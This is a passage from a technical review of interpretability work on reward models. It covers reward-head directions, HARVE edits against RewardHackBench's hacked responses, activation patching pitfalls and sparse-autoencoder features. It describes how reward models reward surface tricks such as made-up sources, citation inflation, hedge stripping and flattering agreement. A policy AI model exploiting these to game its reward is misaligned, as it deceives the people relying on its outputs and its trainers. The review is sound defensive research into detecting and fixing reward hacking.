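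For the same reason, the slopes give almost no information beyond the cosines. If the gains are fairly even, each slope is roughly the cosine multiplied by a constant, which is about 2.9 in Skywork. Small deviations from that ratio could come from uneven gains or from the 16-bit arithmetic. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be a more informative test, because later layers could then amplify them, cancel them or make no use of them.

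It is also odd that the confidence and hedging directions both align positively with w, since the two styles are near opposites and exactly opposite directions would have cosines of opposite sign. If the confidence direction is instead a shared part plus a confidence part, and the hedging direction is the same shared part minus the confidence part, then the shared part contributes 0.253 to each cosine and the confidence part contributes only 0.008.

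A shared part would also explain why all six cosines fall in a narrow range. It might come from the examples, for example if the positive ones are fuller or better written. Cosines between the six concept directions would help test whether they have a shared part.

Nadaf's separate tests of wording give more reason for doubt. Skywork scored authoritative wording lower than hedged wording, and longer responses lower than shorter ones, although its confidence and verbosity directions both align positively with w. Each test used only two or three pairs, so they can't establish that Skywork has either bias, but they do suggest that the sign of a concept's effect depends on the chosen examples.

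Skywork also penalised flattering agreement with a false claim, even though the agreement direction had the highest cosine of the six. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That could be true, but a shared component would also produce the positive cosine.

ArmoRM's cosines are much smaller, and Nadaf concludes that its reward doesn't align cleanly with any single concept. However, those cosines use the averaged weight vector, while the actual reward uses weights that depend on the prompt. The ratio of slope to cosine therefore varies from 0.046 to 0.102, so in this model the slope contains information that the cosine doesn't.

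ArmoRM's slopes are about 1% of Skywork's, mostly because the two models' reward scales differ. The average slope is about 13% of the model's average margin on Nadaf's preference pairs for Skywork and 8% for ArmoRM.

### Directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity

Nadaf's library can also compute a direction for each kind of preference, by subtracting the dispreferred response's hidden state from the preferred one's and averaging over pairs. The cosines between the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity range from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. The cosine between verbosity and correctness in Skywork is therefore at least 0.534. This bound is the closest thing to a published measurement of how much a style direction overlaps with a correctness direction in a reward model.

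All four directions run from rejected to preferred responses, so each includes anything that generally distinguishes the two groups, such as better writing or a stronger source model. This confounds the measured overlap. The "verbosity" direction doesn't compare long and short answers of equal correctness, so the overlap may have little to do with length.

The directions could also overlap because each aligns with w. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with w but are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of 0.09 with each other. For w alone to produce the lowest Skywork value, 0.534, both would need cosines of 0.73 with w, more than twice the cosine of any concept in the table above. If the quality directions are no more closely aligned with w than the concepts are, most of their overlap must come from something else. Subtracting each direction's component along w and recomputing the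 cosines would test this.

### HARVE: editing the head with several directions

Nadaf proposed a future experiment that would subtract from w its component along an exploitable concept. Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, does this for several directions at once and uses RewardHackBench's pairs of gold and hacked responses.

1. Score the training pairs with the reward model, and select the three or four professional categories with the lowest accuracy as targets.
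2. In each target category, keep only the fooled pairs, in which the model gives the hacked response more reward.
3. Average the hacked hidden state minus the gold one over these pairs, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Find orthogonal unit vectors that span the same space as these directions. HARVE uses singular value decomposition, which does the same job here as Gram-Schmidt.
5. Subtract α times the component of w that lies in this space.

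The last step is equivalent to nulling when α = 1. The experiments used higher strengths, from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited heads penalise the hacking directions rather than just removing their effect on the reward. In RM-Mistral, with α = 2.50, the component of w in the hacking space is reversed and 1.5 times its original size.

The method needs very little data. The training split has 157 pairs, or about 20 per category. Each target category has an average of nine fooled pairs, and some directions are based on only three.

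The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the better response more reward, before and after the edit. "Other" covers the RewardHackBench categories that were not targets.

| Reward model | α | Target | Other | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
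| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

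These are large gains on held-out pairs from the target categories, especially for an edit that changes only one vector. But the paper's summary doesn't match its detailed results. Liu and colleagues report an average target gain of 21.1 percentage points, while the gains in the table average 24.0. They also write that the other categories improved in all eight models, but the table shows declines in three. For RM-Bench, they report an average gain of 2.4 points, but the table's average is 5.3, about half of which comes from RM-Mistral alone.

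The gains on RM-Bench are weaker evidence than the gains on RewardHackBench. Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench into account when they chose α, so it isn't a fully independent test. They also report only Hard accuracy, which would rise even if the edit just penalised elaboration.

The gains were also uneven across subjects. GRM's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths. The smallest Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%.

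HARVE beat fine-tuning on the target categories in every model. Fine-tuning used the same 157 pairs, mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs. But it used a low learning rate and left the reward head frozen, and it improved InternLM2-20B's target accuracy by at most 2.2 points. More thorough fine-tuning might have done better.

### Selecting fooled pairs makes the direction align with w

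Liu and colleagues compared directions computed from all training pairs in the target categories with those computed from the fooled pairs only. The average cosine with w rose from −0.05 to +0.24. They conclude that fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model rewards when it prefers a hacked response.

The positive sign was guaranteed because w·(h_hacked − h_gold) is positive by definition in every fooled pair, and so is its average over any set of them. This would happen even if the two responses differed only by random noise. For nine selected pairs, the expected cosine is about 0.04 if the noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and about 0.23 if it is spread over only 100. The second value is very close to the one Liu and colleagues found.

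A suitable control would be to subtract the lower-scoring response's hidden state from the higher-scoring one's in each pair, regardless of which response is gold, and average the differences. If the resulting direction had a similar cosine with w, the 0.24 would be weak evidence of hacking.

The cases where selecting only the fooled pairs changed little are more informative. All 20 training pairs for hedge stripping fooled GRM, so both versions of the direction use the same pairs and have a cosine of about 0.33 with w. In InternLM2-1.8B, 15 of the 20 pairs with a missing legal element fooled the model, and the cosine was already 0.54 before selection. These results are much stronger evidence that a model rewards a consistent difference between hacked and gold responses than FsfairX's result for citation inflation, where selecting 3 of 19 pairs changed the cosine from −0.15 to +0.06.

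Selecting the fooled pairs is still useful in practice because it gives a direction worth reducing with the edit. If the average cosine over all pairs is negative, the model already penalises that average direction, and removing it would help the hacked responses. The held-out results show whether reducing the fooled-pair direction helps on new pairs.

### Splitting hacking directions into style and a remainder

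To find out how much of each hacking direction was style, Liu and colleagues computed a style direction from gold responses in the non-target categories. They subtracted the average hidden state of the shortest quarter of these responses, by token count, from that of the longest quarter. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a part orthogonal to it.

The cosine between the hacking and style directions averaged 0.40, with model averages from 0.17 to 0.65. At a cosine of 0.40, a unit-length hacking direction has a component of length 0.40 along the style direction and one of length 0.92 perpendicular to it, so most of a typical hacking direction lies outside the style direction.

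The style direction is doubtful because it comes from comparing long and short answers to different questions. A tenant asking about several defences against eviction needs a longer answer than someone asking about a single rule. The direction may therefore reflect the topic and difficulty of the question, along with anything else that differs between long and short answers. Comparing long and short versions of the same answer would have separated length from content better.

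Liu and colleagues argue that the direction captures elaboration and polish more than literal length, because movement along it within pairs had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count. But when pairs are matched for length, that difference varies little, which can keep the correlation low. In the hedge-stripping category, 70% to 85% of training pairs differ by at most five tokens.

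In the two models tested, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.74 for responses with made-up sources, which averaged 36 to 44 tokens longer than the gold responses. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.55 for responses with extra citations, which were also longer. The direction probably tracks length in some kinds of text but not in others.

### Do style and the remainder interact?

Liu and colleagues next removed the style direction, the remainders or the full hacking directions, and measured the change in how often each model preferred the gold response. These are the changes in the target categories, in percentage points:

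| Reward model | Style only | Remainders only | Sum of the two | Full hacking directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −3.99 | +5.95 | +1.96 | +27.89 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −15.36 | +3.93 | −11.43 | +19.64 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | +8.58 | +2.80 | +11.38 | +27.26 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | +1.09 | +6.93 | +8.02 | +10.91 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | +3.52 | +5.14 | +8.66 | +13.00 |
| FsfairX-8B | −2.05 | +7.66 | +5.61 | +13.77 |
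| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | +1.36 | +1.80 | +3.16 | +12.24 |
| InternLM2-20B | +0.36 | +8.34 | +8.70 | +8.68 |
| Average | −0.81 | +5.32 | +4.51 | +16.67 |

Because the full directions helped much more than the two parts combined, Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact. But a linear head doesn't allow such an interaction, because if a hacked response differs from the gold one by a shift along a hacking direction, the change in reward is exactly the style part's contribution plus the remainder's.

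The surplus can come from counting wins instead of measuring margins. Suppose a hacked response gains 1 reward from the style part and 1 from the remainder, and loses 0.5 because its content is worse. It then leads the gold response by 1.5. Removing either part cuts the lead to 0.5, so the hacked response still wins, but removing both puts the gold response ahead by 0.5. If every pair were like this, removing either part alone would leave the gold response's win rate at 0%, and removing both would raise it to 100%, even though the two parts' effects on reward are additive.

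Using several hacking directions creates another difference. With four target categories, the full hacking directions span at most four dimensions. Their remainders can also span four, and the style direction adds a fifth, orthogonal to the rest. Removing all five dimensions would change every margin by exactly the sum of the changes from removing style and the remainders separately. But the "full" condition removes only the four original directions, each a mix of style and a remainder, so its effect on the margins may not equal that sum.

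A better test would therefore remove the style direction and the remainders together and report the average change in margin. With a linear head, this change must equal the sum of the separate changes, so the test would only check the calculations. Features may well interact in earlier, nonlinear layers, but editing the head can't detect that.

Removing only the style direction from InternLM2-1.8B reduced its preference for gold responses by 15.36 points in the target categories and 11.16 in the others. Part of what Liu and colleagues call style was evidently helping the model recognise better answers. Because the direction was built from answers to different questions, it is unclear whether that part was elaboration, topic or something closer to correctness.

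## Activation patching: swapping internal states between responses

Editing the reward head tests what the last hidden state contributes to the reward, but not which earlier layers produced that contribution. Activation patching can test those layers because the experimenter swaps the output of a single component, such as one attention or MLP layer, and runs the rest of the network as usual.

### One pair, step by step

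Take a preferred response with a reward of 4.0 and a dispreferred one with a reward of 1.0 (invented numbers). Nadaf's library, reward-lens, patches such a pair as follows:

1. Run both responses through the reward model and save every component's output at every token.
2. Run the preferred response again, but replace one component's output with the output saved from the dispreferred response.
3. Let the later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and read the new reward.
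4. Restore the component and repeat with the next one.

If the reward falls from 4.0 to 2.5, the patching effect is 1.5. Dividing this by the original margin of 3.0 gives a normalised effect of 0.5. A normalised effect of 0 means the swap did not change the reward, and 1 means it removed the whole preference.

Researchers call this direction of copying noising. Denoising goes the other way, and zero ablation needs no second response.

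| Mode | Output inserted | Response that is rerun | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | From the dispreferred response | Preferred | The component is necessary for the higher reward |
| Denoising | From the preferred response | Dispreferred | The component is sufficient to restore the higher reward |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Preferred | The reward depends on something the component does |

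Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that noising and denoising can give different results, so a component that has no effect in one may still matter. Suppose the reward stays high if either of two components detects a direct tone. Noising one of them has no effect, because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the reward. If both components are required, noising either one lowers the reward, but denoising only one has no effect.

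Denoising can also make a late component look more important than it is. Its saved output already reflects what every earlier layer computed from the preferred response, so inserting it may restore the reward even if those layers did most of the relevant computation.

Zero ablation has the same problem as nulling in a middle layer, because zero isn't a neutral value for most components. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly better to replace a component's output with its average over a dataset, but they generally prefer to swap outputs between two inputs. A swap traces only what differs between those inputs, whereas an ablation also removes whatever the component does for both. This advantage is small with ordinary preference pairs, because the two responses differ in wording, content and length. Tracing style requires swapping between responses that differ only in style.

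For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring the effect as a difference between the scores of two candidate words, partly because anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. A patched run of a reward model gives only one reward, so nothing cancels. If a swap lowers the reward simply by disrupting the network, the drop still looks like evidence under noising that the component is necessary.

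### Responses of different lengths

To swap outputs, the experimenter has to match the tokens in one response to those in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing a key phrase with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Style edits rarely allow this, because a hedge at the start of an answer shifts every later token, and most of a verbose answer has no counterpart in the concise one.

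Reward-lens matches tokens by position and stops at the end of the shorter sequence. This works for the shared prompt, where both passes have identical activations and the swap changes nothing. In the responses it causes two problems:

- **Mismatched words.** Once the wording diverges, the 57th token may be a verb in one response and a bracket in the other. The swap then gives one word the output that the component computed for another.
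- **A mismatched ending.** If the inserted output comes from a 100-token response and the rerun response has 300 tokens, the last 200 tokens keep their own outputs. That includes the last token, which is the only one the reward head reads. If the lengths are the other way round, the last token receives an output from the middle of the longer response.

Nadaf considers truncation the right choice for two responses to the same prompt. Truncation makes the results hard to interpret for pairs that differ in length, and there are three alternatives.

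One option is to make edits of equal length, such as replacing "certainly" with "possibly" when both have the same number of tokens. This suits tone and some kinds of hedging but can't test length. Matching word counts, as RewardHackBench does, isn't enough because the individual words don't line up.

Another option is to patch only the last token. Both responses usually end with the same end-of-turn marker, so these positions at least have the same role. The experimenter swaps the whole residual stream at that token after each layer in turn. In a Llama model, the swap has no effect before the first layer, since both markers have the same embedding, and transfers the entire margin after the last layer. In between, the swap's effect shows how much of the difference has reached the last token by each layer, but not where the network processed that difference at earlier tokens.

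The narrowest option is to patch only the component along a style direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

Researchers can patch only the style component of a hidden state by replacing the target response's component along a unit style direction v with the source's. If they do this at the input to a linear reward head with weights w, the reward changes by (v·(h_source − h_target))(v·w), so they can calculate the effect without rerunning the model. If they patch a middle layer instead, they need to rerun the later layers, which lets them see what those layers do with the style signal.

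### Separating a style effect from a correctness effect

The two-by-two grid of correct and incorrect, plain and verbose answers also works for patching. For each component, the experimenter would make two kinds of swap:

- Swap plain and verbose answers while holding correctness fixed, once for the correct pair and once for the incorrect pair.
- Swap correct and incorrect answers while holding style fixed, once for the plain pair and once for the verbose pair.

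Patching a component that carries only style would change the reward in the style swaps but barely change it in the correctness swaps. If a style swap lowers the reward of the correct answer but raises the reward of the incorrect one, style and correctness interact at that component or in a later layer.

The design also needs a control swap between two answers that match in style and correctness, such as two concise, correct solutions to the same maths problem. Any effect of this swap comes from the wording or from the disruption that swapping causes, so a style effect is convincing only if it's clearly larger than this one.

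The normalised effect is a poor measure for style swaps because a plain and a verbose answer may have nearly equal rewards, and dividing by that small difference makes even a tiny effect look large. Reporting effects in reward units, or dividing them by the standard deviation of rewards on a reference set, avoids this.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a reward model. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes patching to confirm which parts of a reward model handle rare inputs, but has no experiments. RM-Bench and the hedging pairs of Fein and colleagues already provide suitable responses for all four cells. Computing time may partly explain the gap. Nadaf reports that noising all 64 components for one pair takes about 30 minutes on an A100 GPU, so four comparisons for each of 100 prompts would take about 200 hours. Patching the residual stream at the last token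 after each of the 32 layers would need half as many reruns.

### The depth at which preferences become readable

Nadaf's experiments on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM begin with a method that changes nothing in the network. The reward lens applies the reward head to the unfinished residual stream at the last token:

r⁽ˡ⁾ = w·h⁽ˡ⁾ + b

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream after layer l. For each preference pair, Nadaf subtracts the dispreferred response's value from the preferred one's and finds the first layer at which this difference reaches half its final size. The table gives that layer's depth as a fraction of the network's total depth, with the standard deviation across pairs.

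| Type of pair | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final margin | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half the preference appears only at about layer 29 of 32. Nadaf takes this as a sign of a single preference mechanism that the network assembles near the output. But training fitted w to the last hidden state, so the lens can miss information that earlier layers store in other directions. Layer 15 might already distinguish the better response along a direction that later layers then rotate towards w. The reward head can read the preference at a depth of 0.90, but the network may have computed it many layers earlier. A probe at each layer, or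 last-token patching, could show whether it did.

The lens also skips the final normalisation at intermediate layers. If the residual stream grows with depth, this pushes the halfway point later, though Nadaf reports that the depths hardly depend on it.

Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 outputs and prompt-dependent gate, but the table suggests that small final margins are a simpler explanation. The halfway point comes earlier when ArmoRM's final margin is smaller, at depths of 0.64, 0.68, 0.73 and 0.78 for margins of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. Half of a very small margin is easy to reach by chance in an early layer, which would lower the average depth and increase the spread. The lens also relies on ArmoRM's averaged weight vector, which only approximates the real head.

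### The additive decomposition and patching disagree

Nadaf next split the reward into one term per component, as described at the start of the report, and ranked the components by the size of their terms. In both models, the last MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category. In Skywork, the top three components for helpfulness, safety and correctness were all MLPs from the last four layers.

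Skywork's top-ten lists don't help to locate style because they are nearly identical for all four types of pair. Between 82% and 100% of the components on any two lists appear on both, probably because these MLPs write large vectors along w for almost any pair. The overlap in ArmoRM is only 43% to 67%, so its ranking depends more on the type of pair.

Nadaf then compared the decomposition with patching. For one pair each of helpfulness, correctness and safety, the library noised all 64 components, numbering the layers from 0 to 31. These are the largest values for the helpfulness pair in Skywork, in reward units:

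| Rank | By term in the decomposition | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31: 5.60 | MLP 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP 30: 1.90 | MLP 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP 29: 0.91 | Attention 0: 6.09 |

The late MLPs that dominate the decomposition had patching effects near zero. On the correctness pair, the largest patching effects came from attention in layers 11, 9 and 14, at 15.75, 13.94 and 13.03. The Spearman rank correlations between the two measures were negative or weak:

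| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf concludes that the decomposition doesn't predict causal importance, and attributes this to redundancy. In this explanation, other paths compensate for changes to a late MLP but cannot compensate for damage to an early layer.

Some disagreement between the decomposition and patching is inevitable. Suppose an early MLP writes a length signal that is orthogonal to w, and a later MLP reads the signal and lowers the reward by 2. The decomposition assigns the whole −2 to the later MLP, but patching either MLP removes the penalty. Components in language models can also compensate for one another. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of a removed component's contribution.

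But redundancy can't explain a near-zero effect for the last MLP. Only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it, so no later component can compensate. If noising replaces the MLP's output at the last token, the reward has to change by w times the difference between the two outputs, which is the MLP's term in the margin, apart from the scale that the normalisation sets. If 5.60 is that term, the patching effect should be substantial too.

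Truncation would explain the result if the dispreferred response was the shorter one, because the swap would have stopped before the last token. The last MLP's patching effect would then be exactly zero, since no attention layer remains to carry changes from earlier tokens to the last one. A change to MLP 30 could reach the last token only through the attention in layer 31. This explanation is an inference from how the library handles length, and repeating the experiment on the last token alone would settle it.

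### An effect larger than the margin

The effect of 30.31 for Skywork's first MLP is also suspiciously large. The average margin on helpfulness pairs is 6.4, so this one swap changed the reward by nearly five times the usual difference between the two responses. The largest effect on the correctness pair, 15.75, is 3.5 times the average margin there. The two test pairs may have had unusually large margins, but probably not large enough to explain these effects. Replacing one response's entire forward pass with the other's would change the reward by exactly the margin, so a much larger effect suggests that the partial swap created a state that neither response produces.

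The mismatched words are a likely cause. The first MLP runs before the network has combined much context, so its output depends heavily on the word at each position. After the swap, wherever the responses differ, the residual stream contains one word's embedding plus the first MLP's output for a different word. Ordinary text never produces this combination, and all the later layers receive it as input. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, so its large effect here may have little to do with helpfulness.

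Their own experiments show how much the choice of swap matters. They patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, such as one asking where the Eiffel Tower is. When they made the second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings, the peak effect was two to five times as high as when they substituted another landmark's name. They suspect that the noise puts the network in states it doesn't normally enter, but they don't claim that the larger effects are false.

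In Skywork, the mismatched words would inflate the effects of early layers, and truncation may have erased the effects of late MLPs. Both would lower the rank correlation, so −0.256 is a poor estimate of how far the decomposition departs from causal importance. ArmoRM's results also depend on a few extreme components. On its correctness pair, the Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of their ranks, was +0.42, while the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf acknowledges that each figure is a point estimate from one pair, but regards the overall conclusion as robust because it holds across six comparisons. However, all six used the same truncation, so they could share the same error.

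The decomposition still can't replace an intervention, as the length example shows. But these experiments don't establish that early layers matter most to the reward, or that late MLPs matter little.

### Checking for abnormal states

Reward-lens includes a check for swaps that push activations outside their normal range. It runs ordinary responses through the model and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of each component's output. For an inserted output a, it then computes the Mahalanobis distance:

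D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single number instead of a vector, D would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The library flags any swap with D above 2 and classifies it as harmless if its effect on the reward is less than 10% of the original margin, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score is the share of components without a pernicious swap, and the library issues a warning if the score is below 0.7. Nadaf doesn't report using this check on the experiments above.

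As described, the check uses a threshold of 2, which suits one dimension. But in a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a typical point has a D of about 64, the square root of 4,096, so the formula would flag almost every output. "Pernicious" would then mean only that the effect was at least 10% of the margin, and the reliability score would fall as the number of important components rose. Comparing D with its usual values on held-out responses would give a sensible threshold.

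The other flaw is that noising inserts an output from a real response, so the output is normal for its component and only its combination with the rest of the residual stream is abnormal. Measuring D on the residual stream after the swap would come closer to detecting that abnormal combination.

### Patching along a direction can create an effect

Patching only one direction avoids swapping everything else, but it can fail in its own way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The network multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so the output equals x.

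- The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call this direction disconnected.
- The second would affect the output but is always 0. They call it dormant.
- The third carries the input to the output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the disconnected and dormant values, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. This is the same output that changing the input to 5 would produce, even though the patch didn't change the third value, which normally carries the signal. The inputs differ in the disconnected value, and patching along the halfway direction used that difference to activate the dormant value.

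The same can happen at a reward head. In the earlier probe example, hedging moved h by (1, 0), and logistic regression detected it best with the weights (1, −1). If the reward head's weights are w = (0, 1), hedging has no effect on the reward. Patching from a hedged response into an unhedged one along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, adds (0.5, −0.5) to h and lowers the reward by 0.5. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that this reward model penalises hedging.

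The difference-of-means direction gives the right answer, 0. More generally, let d be the average of h_source − h_target over a set of pairs, and let p be d scaled to length 1. The average effect of patching along p at the reward head is

(p·d)(p·w) = ‖d‖(p·w) = d·w

This is the average margin of those pairs, so the patch can't create an average effect that the responses themselves don't have. That is guaranteed only at the last layer and for the pairs used to compute p. The risk of creating such an effect is greatest for probe weights and for directions optimised to change the output.

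Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence that names two people, mentions one of them again as the giver of a gift, and stops before naming the recipient, so the correct answer is the other person's name. The researchers optimised a direction so that patching along it would have the same effect as swapping the two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the correct name. Values above 100% mean the model favoured the wrong name on average.

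| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The optimised direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the entire MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name, and earlier work had found that this MLP plays almost no part in the task. The 46.7% effect therefore doesn't show that the MLP normally carries the information. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because every update to that token has to pass through it.

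### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that a faithful direction can also include a part that the next layer ignores. Inputs naturally vary in many directions at once, and not all of that variation has to affect the output. The objection is fair, since actually lengthening a response surely moves a reward model's hidden state partly along w and partly along some of the 4,095 directions orthogonal to it.

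They also claim that the test, which keeps only the part the next step reads, would reject the third hidden value in the tiny network even though that value carries the signal. They calculate an output of 5 with the full patch and only 1.8 with the reduced one. But they use a direction vector shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. With the vector rescaled, the reduced patch also gives 5, so the direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction passes too, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test separates real directions from illusory ones.

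A single reward head also depends on only one direction, w, so patching along w transfers the pair's whole margin. The equivalent test at the head therefore checks whether patching along a style direction changes the reward more than the style edit itself does.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues see the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage reduction in log-odds can look large if the model was barely confident before patching. That is true in principle, but the model's average odds here were about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would bring them down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size from one component is significant,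 because three such shifts together could change the answer.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues optimised a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted to one example may work only for that example. An experimenter testing a style direction in a reward model should compute it from many pairs, patch along it in held-out pairs, and swap the whole residual stream at the same layer and token for comparison. If the whole swap changes the reward much less than the patch along the direction, either the patch has created the effect or the rest of the residual stream normally cancels it.

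## Neurons and sparse features that carry style

Every direction discussed so far came from examples that a researcher built to capture a bias they already suspected. Researchers can't build contrast pairs for a bias they haven't thought of, such as a dislike of web addresses. Some therefore start with smaller units inside the network, measure how much each one affects the reward, and then investigate what it responds to.

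The simplest unit is a neuron, one of the numbers that an MLP computes before writing to the residual stream. Neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to avoid this problem by rewriting a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable feature.

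### Training a sparse autoencoder and reading its features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a long list of activations f, and a decoder uses them to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, and M is much larger than the number of entries in h. Training minimises

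‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h, and the second pushes most activations to zero. The training data need no labels. SparseRM uses dictionaries from ordinary language models to build new reward models, but researchers can use the same tool to examine an existing reward model.

At the last layer, substituting the reconstruction into the reward formula gives

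r = f₁(w·d₁) + … + f_M(w·d_M) + w·b_d + b + w·(h − ĥ)

A feature with an activation of 3 and w·dᵢ = −0.4 therefore lowers the reward by 1.2. The final term is the part of the reward that the dictionary doesn't capture, and it can be large even when the reconstruction error is small. If h = (10, 1) and ĥ = (10, 0), the squared error is only about 1% of the squared length of h. But with w = (0, 1), the reward drops from w·h = 1 to w·ĥ = 0.

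At an earlier layer, w·dᵢ isn't enough because later layers transform the feature. The analyst instead ablates it, by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream and rerunning the rest of the network. Doing this for tens of thousands of features is slow. Attribution patching estimates the change in reward from each ablation as

−fᵢ × ∂r/∂fᵢ

One backward pass gives these derivatives for all the features. Because this is a linear approximation, the analyst still needs to check the most promising features by ablating them.

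### Surface features in a 2024 preference model

In the LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) comes closest to searching without naming a bias in advance. The preference model, or reward model, was built from GPT-J, which has roughly 7 billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Jannik Brinkmann trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of its layers.

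Riggs took the 2,000 response pairs with the largest differences in reward and used attribution patching to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most. He ablated these one at a time, read the examples where the reward changed most, and guessed what each feature represented. He then wrote new prompts and responses to test his guesses.

| Text in the response | Effect on reward | After ablating the features found |
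|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | Reward rises, but a gap remains |
| Repeated answers | Lower | The gap mostly closes |
| Web addresses | Lower | A gap remains after ablating five features |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | The gain shrinks and sometimes disappears |
| "You're right" and an admission of error | Higher | The gain shrinks, but part of it remains |

In one example, ablating a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Some of the reward model's preferences were undesirable. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and an answer with a made-up web address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

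Riggs gives no overall percentage for how much the ablations closed the reward gaps, and acknowledges that they didn't explain the gaps fully. One likely reason is that the dictionary split some styles across several features. It had one feature for repeated text and another for punctuation after repeated text, and he had to ablate both to bring the rewards of repeated answers close to the others. Several more features responded to different parts of a web address. Ablating a single feature can therefore understate how much a style matters, and it's hard to know whether all the related features have been found.

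On average across several prompts, ablating the repetition features had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on unrelated responses. This is good evidence that these features respond to repetition. The guesses that other features represented film titles and famous names failed the same kind of test. Ablating those features changed the reward, but Riggs couldn't exploit them by writing new prompts. He suspects that they respond to items in a list instead.

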